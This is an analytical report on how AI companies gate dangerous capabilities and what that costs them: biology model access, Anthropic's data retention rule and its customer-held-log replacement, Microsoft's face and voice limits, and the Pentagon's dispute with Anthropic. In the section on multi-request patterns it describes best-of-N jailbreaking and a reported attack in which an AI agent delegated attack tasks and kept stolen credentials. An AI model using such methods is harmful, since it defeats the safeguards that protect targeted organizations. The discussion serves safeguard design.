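Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, which handles them itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in this field, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 was far behind Fable at first. In September it scored 29.0% on a test of scientific research by AI agents, while Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. The test covers science in general, so it is only a rough guide to what a biologist loses by using Opus 5 instead.

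Protein design shows the value of the restricted ability more directly. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, and a molecule that does this is called a binder. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders for 12 proteins and sent the designs to two outside organizations to test. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At a 12.5% success rate, a laboratory would have to make and test about 80 designs to get ten binders, compared with about 20 at 50%.

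A downgrade can also spoil a study without anyone noticing, if a researcher runs the same analysis on many samples and the filter sends some to the weaker model. IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to record the exact model, the time and every downgrade.

### Who gets left out

Both companies started with American organizations and favored those with compliance departments. A fair objection is that this leaves out small firms, universities and most of the world's scientists, some of whom study diseases that large drug companies neglect.

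OpenAI has done more to meet the objection. It opened the program to other countries after seven weeks and gives free seats to laboratories at US universities through its Rosalind Academic Plan. The plan doesn't include API access, which a laboratory would need to build the model into its own software. A university outside the United States has to apply through an Enterprise or Business agreement, and approval of one department doesn't cover the others.

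OpenAI also has a separate, much larger program, which promises 100,000 researchers free use of its frontier models but not GPT-Rosalind (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). SiliconANGLE (2026) expects the giveaway to help sales, since colleagues of the first users may buy subscriptions.

Anthropic has responded mostly with discounts. In August it opened 10,000 seats for scientists worldwide for one year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage, cost $15 a month. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, and Anthropic assesses those applications for biosecurity. In October it announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups (Anthropic, *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, 2026).

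These offers lower the price, but the complaint is mainly about permission. Anthropic said in August that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models, so a mathematician with a free seat gets more from its science program than a virologist does. The free seats go only to academic and nonprofit laboratories, which excludes biotech startups. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to give foreign partners access to Mythos as quickly as possible.

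A ten-person startup can apply for GPT-Rosalind, but it needs insider-risk controls and someone accountable for safety, and these cost a small firm proportionally more. OpenAI also limits approved customers to internal research. That suits a drug company, which sells drugs, but rules out a startup that sells analysis software to other laboratories.

Some of this exclusion makes sense as a safety measure, because a laboratory with poor account security is easy to break into. But AI companies also have little financial reason to admit more small laboratories. Suppose 20 large drug companies account for 80% of the spending on restricted biology models and 1,000 small laboratories account for the rest. A program that approves only the large companies turns away 98% of the customers but only 20% of the money. To earn that 20%, the AI company would have to review 1,000 more customers, each with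 its own risk of a leak.

### How much money is at stake

OpenAI added the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk to its list of announced customers in June. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* includes endorsements from executives at AstraZeneca, Genmab and Veeva, but they praise Claude in general and don't mention Mythos. When Anthropic entered the field in October 2025, CryptoRank reported that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude.

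Neither company reports separately what its biology program earns. The names on OpenAI's list are particularly weak evidence of income, because GPT-Rosalind was free for nearly six months and customers have been paying for only two months.

Drug companies' research budgets still allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. Several of the largest companies each spend more than $10 billion a year on research. If ten companies each spent 1% of a $10 billion budget on one AI company's restricted models, that AI company would earn $1 billion a year from them. That is about 1.5% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its July-to-September rate. The share could grow if AI takes over more laboratory work, but for now biology is a small market next to coding.

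Anthropic's loss from the restriction is smaller still, since many blocked researchers keep using the weaker model. At list prices, a laboratory that runs the same job on Opus 5.5 instead of Mythos 5.2 pays half as much, so Anthropic keeps half the revenue. The larger risk is that a drug company moves all its work to OpenAI, which offered a biology model months earlier.

Approved access can probably recover most of what remains. If paperwork drove away a tenth of the large companies' spending in the example above, the AI company would recover 72% of the restricted revenue at ordinary prices. With a 50% premium like the one on GPT-6 Rosalind, it would recover 108%, or 81% if the buyers cut their use by a quarter. A high price could therefore make restricted biology about as profitable as open sale, before the cost of checks. Both companies have good reasons to keep biology restricted for longer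 than cybersecurity, because opening it up would bring in little extra income and could lead to a catastrophe.

Anthropic may also earn money from the restricted ability without selling access to it. In June it started a program to develop drugs for diseases that the industry isn't prioritizing. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in September it opened a laboratory where Claude will control robots. Anthropic says it is not competing with drug companies, and Deutscher suggests that it may license its discoveries to them. Anthropic doesn't have to vet outsiders for work in its own laboratory. Having that laboratory also gives it a reason to approve others slowly, since they would get the same model that its own scientists use.

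## The 30-day data rule and the business customers who objected

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it began keeping all Fable and Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of customers whose contracts promised zero data retention. A drug company that doesn't want Anthropic to hold its unpublished molecules therefore can't avoid the rule by staying with the public model. Filters and vetting mostly inconvenience people who want exploits or pathogen data, but the retention rule also affected banks that wanted help with spreadsheets. No approved tier could make up for the income the rule put at risk.

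### What the rule required

The rule covers Mythos-class models, meaning Mythos, Fable and any later models with similar abilities. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that nothing changed for consumers, because the company already kept their conversations. The rule affected only organizations with zero retention, whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned clients that using one of these models voided a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, and that they could not opt out.

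A company could limit the rule's effect. Older models kept their existing terms, and a company could turn on retention in just one workspace (a separate area of its account). So a bank could use Fable for its advertising and an older Opus model for client files.

Anthropic promised not to train on the stored text, and by default none of its staff could read it. If an automatic system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded the access. Anthropic deleted unflagged text after 30 days unless the law required it to keep a copy. It could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

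### Patterns that a single-request filter misses

A safeguard classifier judges each request separately, so it can miss attacks spread across many requests. Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance that at least one will. Anyone looking at the 300 requests together would spot the attack immediately.

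Anthropic could catch this attack without storing the text, by counting how many of an account's requests the filter blocked. Storage matters more when no single request looks bad. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organizations. In it, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

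Stored traffic can also expose a stolen login, because the thief's requests differ from the account's usual ones. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can search recent traffic to see who has used it.

A patient attacker can still spread the work over more than 30 days. In its September announcement on retention, Anthropic cites "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but doesn't give the number of attacks found only through stored data. The rule makes sense given how attacks work, but outsiders have little evidence of how much it caught.

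### Why customers refused

Many firms in regulated industries work under rules about who may see certain information, such as legally privileged documents, drug-safety reports and financial information that isn't yet public. Anthropic reports hearing, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that the person who reviews a flagged conversation "needs to be one of their own". A law firm, for example, can't easily let an outsider read a client's file that a filter has wrongly flagged as criminal.

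Customers also told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data takes a lot of work, because they have to notify all their own customers, update contracts and audit the new company. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* claims that storing the data would violate the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. That is too strong, because the GDPR lets a company use outside firms to process data under a suitable contract. The burden was real, but for many customers it was probably paperwork and risk rather than a legal ban.

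Software companies often had the same problem with their customers' data. A firm that sells a coding assistant built on Claude sends its customers' code to the model, and it may have promised those customers that nobody else would keep the code.

Any stored copy can also leak or end up in court. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero-retention customers, because it had never stored their data.

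Few customers refused in public. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private test questions. Microsoft, which resells Claude through its own cloud, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over the same concern, according to a headline in TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) also cites an anonymous user whose legal team would not approve the model.

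Anthropic has named many more companies as advisers on the replacement system. It worked with a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, and with Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa. It spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100. This shows the concern was widespread, but a company that advised Anthropic had not necessarily stopped buying Fable. No published figure shows how much business the rule cost.

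### The retreat

In June, Anthropic conceded that retention "carries real costs" with customers, and in a mid-August risk report it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI announced on August 19 that it would not follow Anthropic's 30-day rule. The next day, Deborah Sophia of Reuters cited a source who said that Anthropic would let business customers keep the 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* notes that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm the plan on X. The source said that Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, which suggests that it was not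 copying OpenAI, though OpenAI's announcement may have affected when the news came out.

On September 1, Anthropic announced the system as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Because it wasn't ready yet, eligible customers could use Fable with true zero retention in the meantime. Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* limits this exemption to a customer's internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. The filters on single requests still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption at any time.

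The system opened as a public beta in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on November 23. Retention by Anthropic or its cloud partners remained the default for everyone else, and the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

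### How customer-held logs work

The new system stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and logs every use. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Automated software then scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or a stolen login. Anthropic runs that software for customers who buy directly, and the cloud provider runs it for Amazon Bedrock customers and deployments that Google manages.

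When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do. No one at Anthropic reviews the conversations.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, and customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. The storage should be cheap. A million dollars of input at Fable 5's list price is 100 billion tokens, or roughly 400 gigabytes of text, which costs about $10 a month to store at typical cloud prices. Staff cost far more. A bank that received 20 alerts a day, each taking half an hour, would need more than one full-time analyst. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves. This moves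 part of the cost of checks, $C$ in the formula for the remaining cost of restraint, from Anthropic to its customers.

The bank's analysts may also do the job better, because they know whether an employee is really testing the payment system this week, which an Anthropic reviewer would have to guess.

The arrangement works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model, because the alert goes to that customer. Limiting the system to eligible organizations reduces this risk. Attacks that involve several customers are another weak point. A criminal with stolen logins at three companies would leave part of the pattern in each company's storage, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether its software could combine the parts.

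The data is still partly within Anthropic's reach, because software that scans a conversation has to decrypt and read it, wherever the customer stores it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies in the summer for failing to explain how their systems would do this, publish an independent audit, or define what counts as unsafe. Neither company had said whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

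### OpenAI's version

OpenAI never required eligible business customers to let it keep their data. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep zero retention for its most capable models, except for suspected images of child sexual abuse, which it must report by law. The post also previewed Private Safety Processing, the monitoring that OpenAI later required of zero-retention customers who wanted GPT-6 Cyber.

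| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default since June | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved reviewers, through a logged process |
| Anthropic, temporary exemption | Nowhere after processing | Nobody |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff |

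The two companies' newer systems are very similar, and both keep a copy of the text somewhere despite the name "zero retention". OpenAI is clearer about enforcement. It receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them, for example against a customer that ignores its alerts. Anthropic's announcement describes the alerts going to the customer but not what Anthropic itself learns.

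OpenAI's terms made Anthropic's 30-day retention rule harder to sustain. OpenAI offers zero retention only to eligible enterprise and API customers, but those were the customers objecting to Anthropic's rule. A bank that objected could buy a strong model from OpenAI without accepting weaker privacy terms.

### The prospectus and the third-quarter slowdown

Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the online storage company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course on the 30-day data rule because "they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* quotes him and calls the rule a big unforced error.

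Anthropic's revenue growth did slow, to about 47% in July to September from about 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the updated prospectus that revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, slightly above the earlier figure of $16.8 billion.

Anthropic's original prospectus, filed on October 26, discusses Fable's retention problems on page 49, according to Mowshowitz. That page is probably in the risk factors, which begin on page 26 and are where companies warn investors about what could hurt the business. A warning there is weak evidence of how much harm has already occurred, but it does show that Anthropic considered the problem serious enough to disclose eight weeks after announcing a solution.

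The percentages also make the slowdown look worse than it was. Revenue grew by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.5 billion in the third, so the dollar increase shrank by only about a fifth. Anthropic would have needed $28 billion in third-quarter revenue to repeat 144% growth, but about $18.3 billion, or $1.3 billion more than it earned, to add another $6.8 billion.

That $1.3 billion is a fairer measure of what needs explaining, and several causes compete for it:

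| Possible cause | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The retention rule | Some customers refused Fable, and Anthropic warned of the risk | They could keep buying older models |
| Lower prices and discounts | Anthropic puts the effect at about $600 million | Lower prices may also have brought in extra use |
| Unpopular Opus models | Mowshowitz reports that people disliked three versions | No dollar figure |
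| Competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Mowshowitz found the model impressive | It was on sale for only the last four weeks |
| A summer lull | Some observers claim that use falls in the third quarter | No dollar figure |
| Action against customers who broke the rules | Such customers supplied 5% to 7% of revenue | Anthropic said that tighter enforcement could affect growth, not how much it had |

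*Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the figures for discounts and for rule-breaking customers. If discounts explain $600 million, all other causes together explain about $700 million, or 4% of the quarter's revenue. The retention rule could account for most of that or very little. This estimate assumes that revenue would otherwise have risen by the same number of dollars as before. If it would have risen by more, the rule could have cost more.

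A recovery in the fourth quarter wouldn't settle the question either, because customers had several reasons to return. On September 1, the day Anthropic announced the exemption, it also released a better model and cut the price of rereading text, which it estimated would make typical work 25% cheaper.

### Concession or redesign

The illustrative company from the first section shows why this rule was under more pressure than the filters. Ordinary uses accounted for 95 of its potential income of 100. Suppose a fifth of that 95 comes from customers who can't accept retention and would have moved half their spending to the new model. That half instead stays on an older model at half the price, as Opus was at Fable's launch. The company then loses 4.75, and its remaining cost of restraint more than doubles, from 4.40 to 9.15. If customer-held logs satisfy nine tenths of those customers, the loss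 falls to about 0.5. These invented numbers show how a condition on ordinary work can cost more than blocking every exploit.

The temporary exemption is the best evidence that Anthropic gave way to commercial pressure. The customers who objected most effectively also had the most money to spend. In mid-August the company called retention essential. Within three weeks it offered its most capable public model to eligible businesses with no retention, and its replacement system didn't reach public beta for another 12 weeks. During that time Anthropic lacked stored traffic for some of its largest customers, even though it had listed stolen enterprise logins among the threats retention was meant to catch.

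The change can be seen as a redesign because customers on the new system must still keep 30 days of data, and automated software still searches it for patterns. Anthropic gave up holding the data and having its own staff read flagged conversations, the parts customers objected to. It had been working on the change for months. A large bank is also safer to exempt than an anonymous subscriber, because Anthropic knows who the bank is and the bank has its own security team. OpenAI chose nearly the same design, which suggests that customer-held logs are a workable compromise that competition won't quickly undo.

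The November system is better described as a redesign, and the exemption as a concession. Commercial pressure changed a condition of access but not the limits on what Fable will do for the public, which cost Anthropic much less.

The exemption was still available in late November, and Anthropic had not announced an end date. While it lasts, some of the world's largest companies can use Fable with less monitoring than small businesses get.

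## Face recognition and cloned voices sold only to approved businesses

Anthropic held its largest customers to its data rule for less than three months, but Microsoft has sold custom artificial voices only to approved customers since 2021, and face recognition on similar terms since 2022. OpenAI has restricted voice cloning, the copying of a particular person's voice, since it first showed the technology in 2024. Microsoft's and OpenAI's limits were all still in force in 2026, largely because they cost the two companies little.

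### Microsoft's Limited Access policy

Microsoft tried this approach with voices first. Its Custom Neural Voice builds an artificial voice from recordings of a real speaker, so a company can give its app or phone line its own voice. Microsoft put it on general sale in February 2021, but only for customers who applied and were approved. Approved customers still could not imitate politicians or government officials, even with their consent, according to iStart's *Digital speech gets neural overhaul*.

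In June 2022 Microsoft (2022) extended similar controls to face recognition as part of new internal rules for building AI. New customers had to apply from that day, and existing ones would lose access unless approved within a year. Uber, a customer at the time, used the technology to check that the person driving matched the driver's account, according to Fortune (2022).

How strict the limits are depends on what the software does with a face. The table follows Microsoft's guidance for developers as of June 2026.

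| Function | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or blurring faces | Hiding bystanders in a photograph | Any customer |
| Matching one face to one record | A bank compares a selfie with a photo ID | Approved customers |
| Searching for one face among many records | An office door opens for enrolled staff | Approved customers, for listed uses |
| Any recognition by or for US state or local police | Identifying a suspect | Nobody |
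| Live recognition on police body or dashboard cameras, in any country | Checking passers-by against a list of suspects | Nobody |
| Guessing emotion, gender or age | Judging a shopper's mood | Nobody, apart from a few accessibility tools |

Public agencies have more permitted uses than businesses. They may search for missing people, respond to life-threatening emergencies, or help to prosecute or defend an adult suspect already in custody.

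Microsoft sells its face recognition and cloned voice services only to "managed customers", meaning those who already deal with a Microsoft account team. This saves it a lot of vetting, because its sales staff already know the buyer. The application is easy for a large company, which fills in a form for each service using a work email address and picks its intended use from a list. Microsoft usually replies within five to ten business days. Applying is nearly useless for a small company, because Microsoft doesn't accept requests to become a managed customer. A four-person firm can at least apply for Anthropic's cybersecurity program on its merits.

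After approval, Microsoft relies heavily on customers to keep their promises. Anyone setting up the face service must agree not to use it for a US police department, but a contractor who broke that agreement would keep access until Microsoft noticed.

### The police ban and the withdrawn features

On June 11, 2020, two years before it introduced the application system, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had strong regulation grounded in human rights. More than six years later, that condition remains unmet. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require explicit approval from Congress for federal biometric systems. The bill is not law, and because it covers federal systems, it might not satisfy Microsoft's condition for local police even if it passed.

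Microsoft tightened the ban in May 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. It clarified that US police also could not use its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it resells OpenAI's models, for face recognition. The wording still covers only state and local police and doesn't mention federal agencies.

Microsoft withdrew emotion reading from general sale in 2022 and offered no approved tier for businesses. It also withdrew features that guessed a person's age and gender or labeled their hair and makeup. It warned that such guesses could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services, and noted that scientists don't agree on what emotions are. Vetting customers can't solve that scientific problem, because an honest employer who uses an unreliable emotion detector on job applicants will still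 treat some of them unfairly.

Microsoft has also kept its application system for voices. In May 2026 one of its support moderators, SRILAKSHMI C (2026), told a customer that custom voices still required a manual review, which typically took one to two weeks. Personal voice, a newer service that copies a voice from a short sample, also requires registration. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft added another service to its Limited Access list in June without announcing it.

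### What became of Voice Engine

In late 2022 OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can copy a voice from a 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023, months before the company announced it by name. Those replies used voices that OpenAI made with professional actors. In November 2023 OpenAI began selling developers six preset voices that ran on the same model, withholding only the ability to copy a voice of the customer's choosing.

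OpenAI previewed its voice-cloning technology on March 29, 2024, after testing it privately with a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) names five of them. The video company HeyGen used it to translate people's speech into other languages while keeping their own voices. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system used a video recorded for a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. Partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices.

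OpenAI said that any wide release of voice-cloning technology should include a check that the speaker had knowingly agreed to be copied, and a list of prominent people whose voices users could not copy. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. That advice made sense whether or not OpenAI released its own model widely, since other companies could already copy voices.

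OpenAI never released Voice Engine to the general public. BGR noted in 2025 that it was still unreleased more than a year after the preview. OpenAI later offered voice cloning to businesses as a feature called Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to the feature in December 2025, but only eligible customers could get it, and they had to go through OpenAI's sales team. This was still the case in September 2026.

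As of October 2026, OpenAI's instructions to developers require the speaker to record a fixed sentence giving consent, and the voice in that recording must match the sample. An organization can make at most 20 voices this way. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention for the process.

However, any developer can now create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. This needs no consent recording because it doesn't copy anyone, and OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person. Most companies that want a distinctive voice for their phone line don't need a real person's voice, so the open feature meets much of the demand for restricted voice cloning.

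### Cloning for anyone with a credit card

Fortune (2024) reported that startups were already selling cloned voices when OpenAI decided to hold back its own. A year later, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six sellers it tested lacked basic protections against cloning a voice without permission. At ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, the investigators only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Descript made them read a consent statement aloud, which they considered easy to bypass. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a clone, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

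Speechify's checks were no stronger in 2026. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by UCLA law students, reports that anyone could clone a voice on a plan advertised at $19 a month. Speechify asked users to read a script but accepted any words, and users could skip the step by uploading a file. The students cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used it to read the message from a 2024 robocall that had reached thousands of New Hampshire voters just before the presidential primary. The federation wants regulators to act against Speechify, so it had reason to pick damaging examples, but anyone with a subscription could check this one.

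ElevenLabs, the best known of these sellers, grew despite weak checks. Investors valued it at $9 million in 2022 and $22 billion in September 2026 (ElevenLabs, 2026). *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the company's annual recurring revenue (subscription income scaled up to a full year) at $700 million in November, up from $600 million in September.

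Losses from cloned voices are harder to measure. PPC Land summarizes the FBI's report for 2025, the first in which the bureau counted AI-related fraud separately, and the complaint against Speechify quotes wider figures on impersonation:

| Reported US losses in 2025 | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Distress scams" | Just over $5 million | Calls that imitate a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice |
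| All AI-related fraud | $893 million | Complaints that mention AI of any kind |
| Government impersonation | Almost $798 million | Scams with or without AI |
| All imposter scams | $3.5 billion | Scams with or without AI |

The bottom two rows are a poor guide to the harm from voice cloning, because impostors were defrauding people by phone and email long before it existed. The figure in the first row is surely too low, because a victim may never learn that the voice was artificial and many victims don't report the crime. SecureWorld's *FBI* adds that callers have moved beyond schemes aimed at grandparents and now imitate a wider range of relatives and friends. The robocall to New Hampshire voters caused a kind of harm that loss figures don't include.

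### Whether the gates reduced harm

Restricting voice cloning to approved customers probably reduced total harm only a little. A swindler whom Microsoft or OpenAI turned away could buy a clone cheaply elsewhere, so they had no reason to steal an approved customer's login. Biometric Update links the New Hampshire call to ElevenLabs, which shows that an attacker could do without the restricted products. Consumer Reports did not test Microsoft or OpenAI, so its results can't show how well their checks would have worked.

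The best argument that OpenAI prevented some harm is that people acting on impulse, unlike determined criminals, often won't search for another seller. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and if it had offered to copy any voice from a 15-second clip, some of them might have used it to harass a colleague or frighten a relative.

Microsoft's police ban had a similar limit. Microsoft could keep its own software out of police hands, but only the police or a legislature could stop them from using another company's. Police in Milwaukee used face recognition while Microsoft's ban was in force, and stopped because their own department banned it. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that cases involving the earlier use were still in the courts in September 2026.

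### Why these limits were cheap to keep

Microsoft doesn't publish what it earns from face recognition or custom voices, but they can't matter much to a company with revenue of about $198 billion in the year to June 2022. If the restricted features would have brought in $200 million a year on open sale, that would be 0.1% of revenue, and Microsoft still sells them to the large customers who were likely to spend the most. With a restricted share of 0.1% instead of 5%, and no loss of ordinary revenue, the formula for the remaining cost of restraint gives about 0.04 instead of 4.1, before the expense of checks.

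The limit hardly reduces Microsoft's ordinary revenue because it applies to a separate function. Developers use one command to find faces and another to identify them, and Microsoft turns off the second for unapproved customers. It needs no classifier to guess customers' intentions, so nobody loses access to harmless features by mistake. A retailer that fails the review can buy face recognition from a specialist and keep its databases and email with Microsoft.

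OpenAI is in much the same position with voices. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) gives a price of $0.05 a minute for its main voice model. A call center that uses a million minutes a month pays $50,000 for the model, and it can use a preset voice or one made from a description. Only customers who need to sound like a particular person need approval.

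ElevenLabs' revenue overstates the business that OpenAI gave up. Businesses supply 55% of the startup's revenue, and much of its growth comes from agents that answer calls, which don't need a cloned voice. If a fifth of its revenue depended on cloning, that would be $140 million a year, less than Anthropic took in on an average day from July to September. Losing a fifth of its revenue would still be serious for ElevenLabs, and the share would have been larger in its early years, when it sold little besides artificial speech. This probably explains much of the difference in caution between the startups and the two larger companies.

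Security work with a coding model doesn't go through a separate command, so Anthropic has to filter its main product, and the filter's mistakes interrupt the programmers who provide most of its income. A customer tired of the interruptions would have to split one job between two tools to move only its security work to a rival, so it may move everything.

The length of time Microsoft's restrictions have lasted is therefore weak evidence that the limits on Claude Fable will last as long. Microsoft may soon provide a closer comparison, because by June 2026 it had applied its managed-customer rule to requests for looser filters and reduced abuse monitoring on the AI models it sells through Azure. Customers use those models for ordinary work as well as sensitive requests, so a customer who is refused has more to gain by leaving than one who only wanted to match faces.

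## Governments as customers and gatekeepers

Microsoft's refusal to sell face recognition to US police has cost it almost nothing. Anthropic put two limits on how the US military could use Claude, and in March 2026 the Defense Department ordered Claude out of its systems. Unlike the banks and laboratories that buy restricted models, a government can also influence who else gets a model and order a company to stop selling one.

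### What the Pentagon bought

Anthropic put Claude on the US government's classified networks in June 2024 and says it was the first developer of leading models to do so. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. Around the same time, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's contract dates from July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations.

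Government customers are simple to vet because their identity is clear. But a company can see little of what an agency does on a classified network, so it relies mainly on the contract. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

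Anthropic gave its reasons in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It thought current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human, and it considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It also wrote that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. If so, the department was objecting to what the exceptions might prevent later.

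### The demand for "any lawful use"

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump announced that every federal agency would stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI.

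Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

The department's case rested largely on a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change the model and its safeguards. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was the software company Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that the exchange raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

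The department's concern is partly reasonable, because an army that builds its planning around one supplier's model is exposed if that supplier changes its mind. Amodei answered that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions covered broad kinds of use, not particular missions. A contract could have addressed the fear of a sudden cutoff, for instance by guaranteeing a period of continued service, but it could not have settled who decides whether an operation counts as mass surveillance.

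### Two laws and two courts

The government did much more than cancel a contract. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out that the ban covering all agencies would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's order to contractors would have excluded any company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude.

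Hegseth had also labeled Anthropic a risk under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Narrower law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Broader law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| First response | Suspended the label on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the label |
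| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |
| Latest known position | Ruling in effect in late September | Request for rehearing undecided on November 20 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the government's supporting record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also blocked the ban covering all agencies and the order to contractors.

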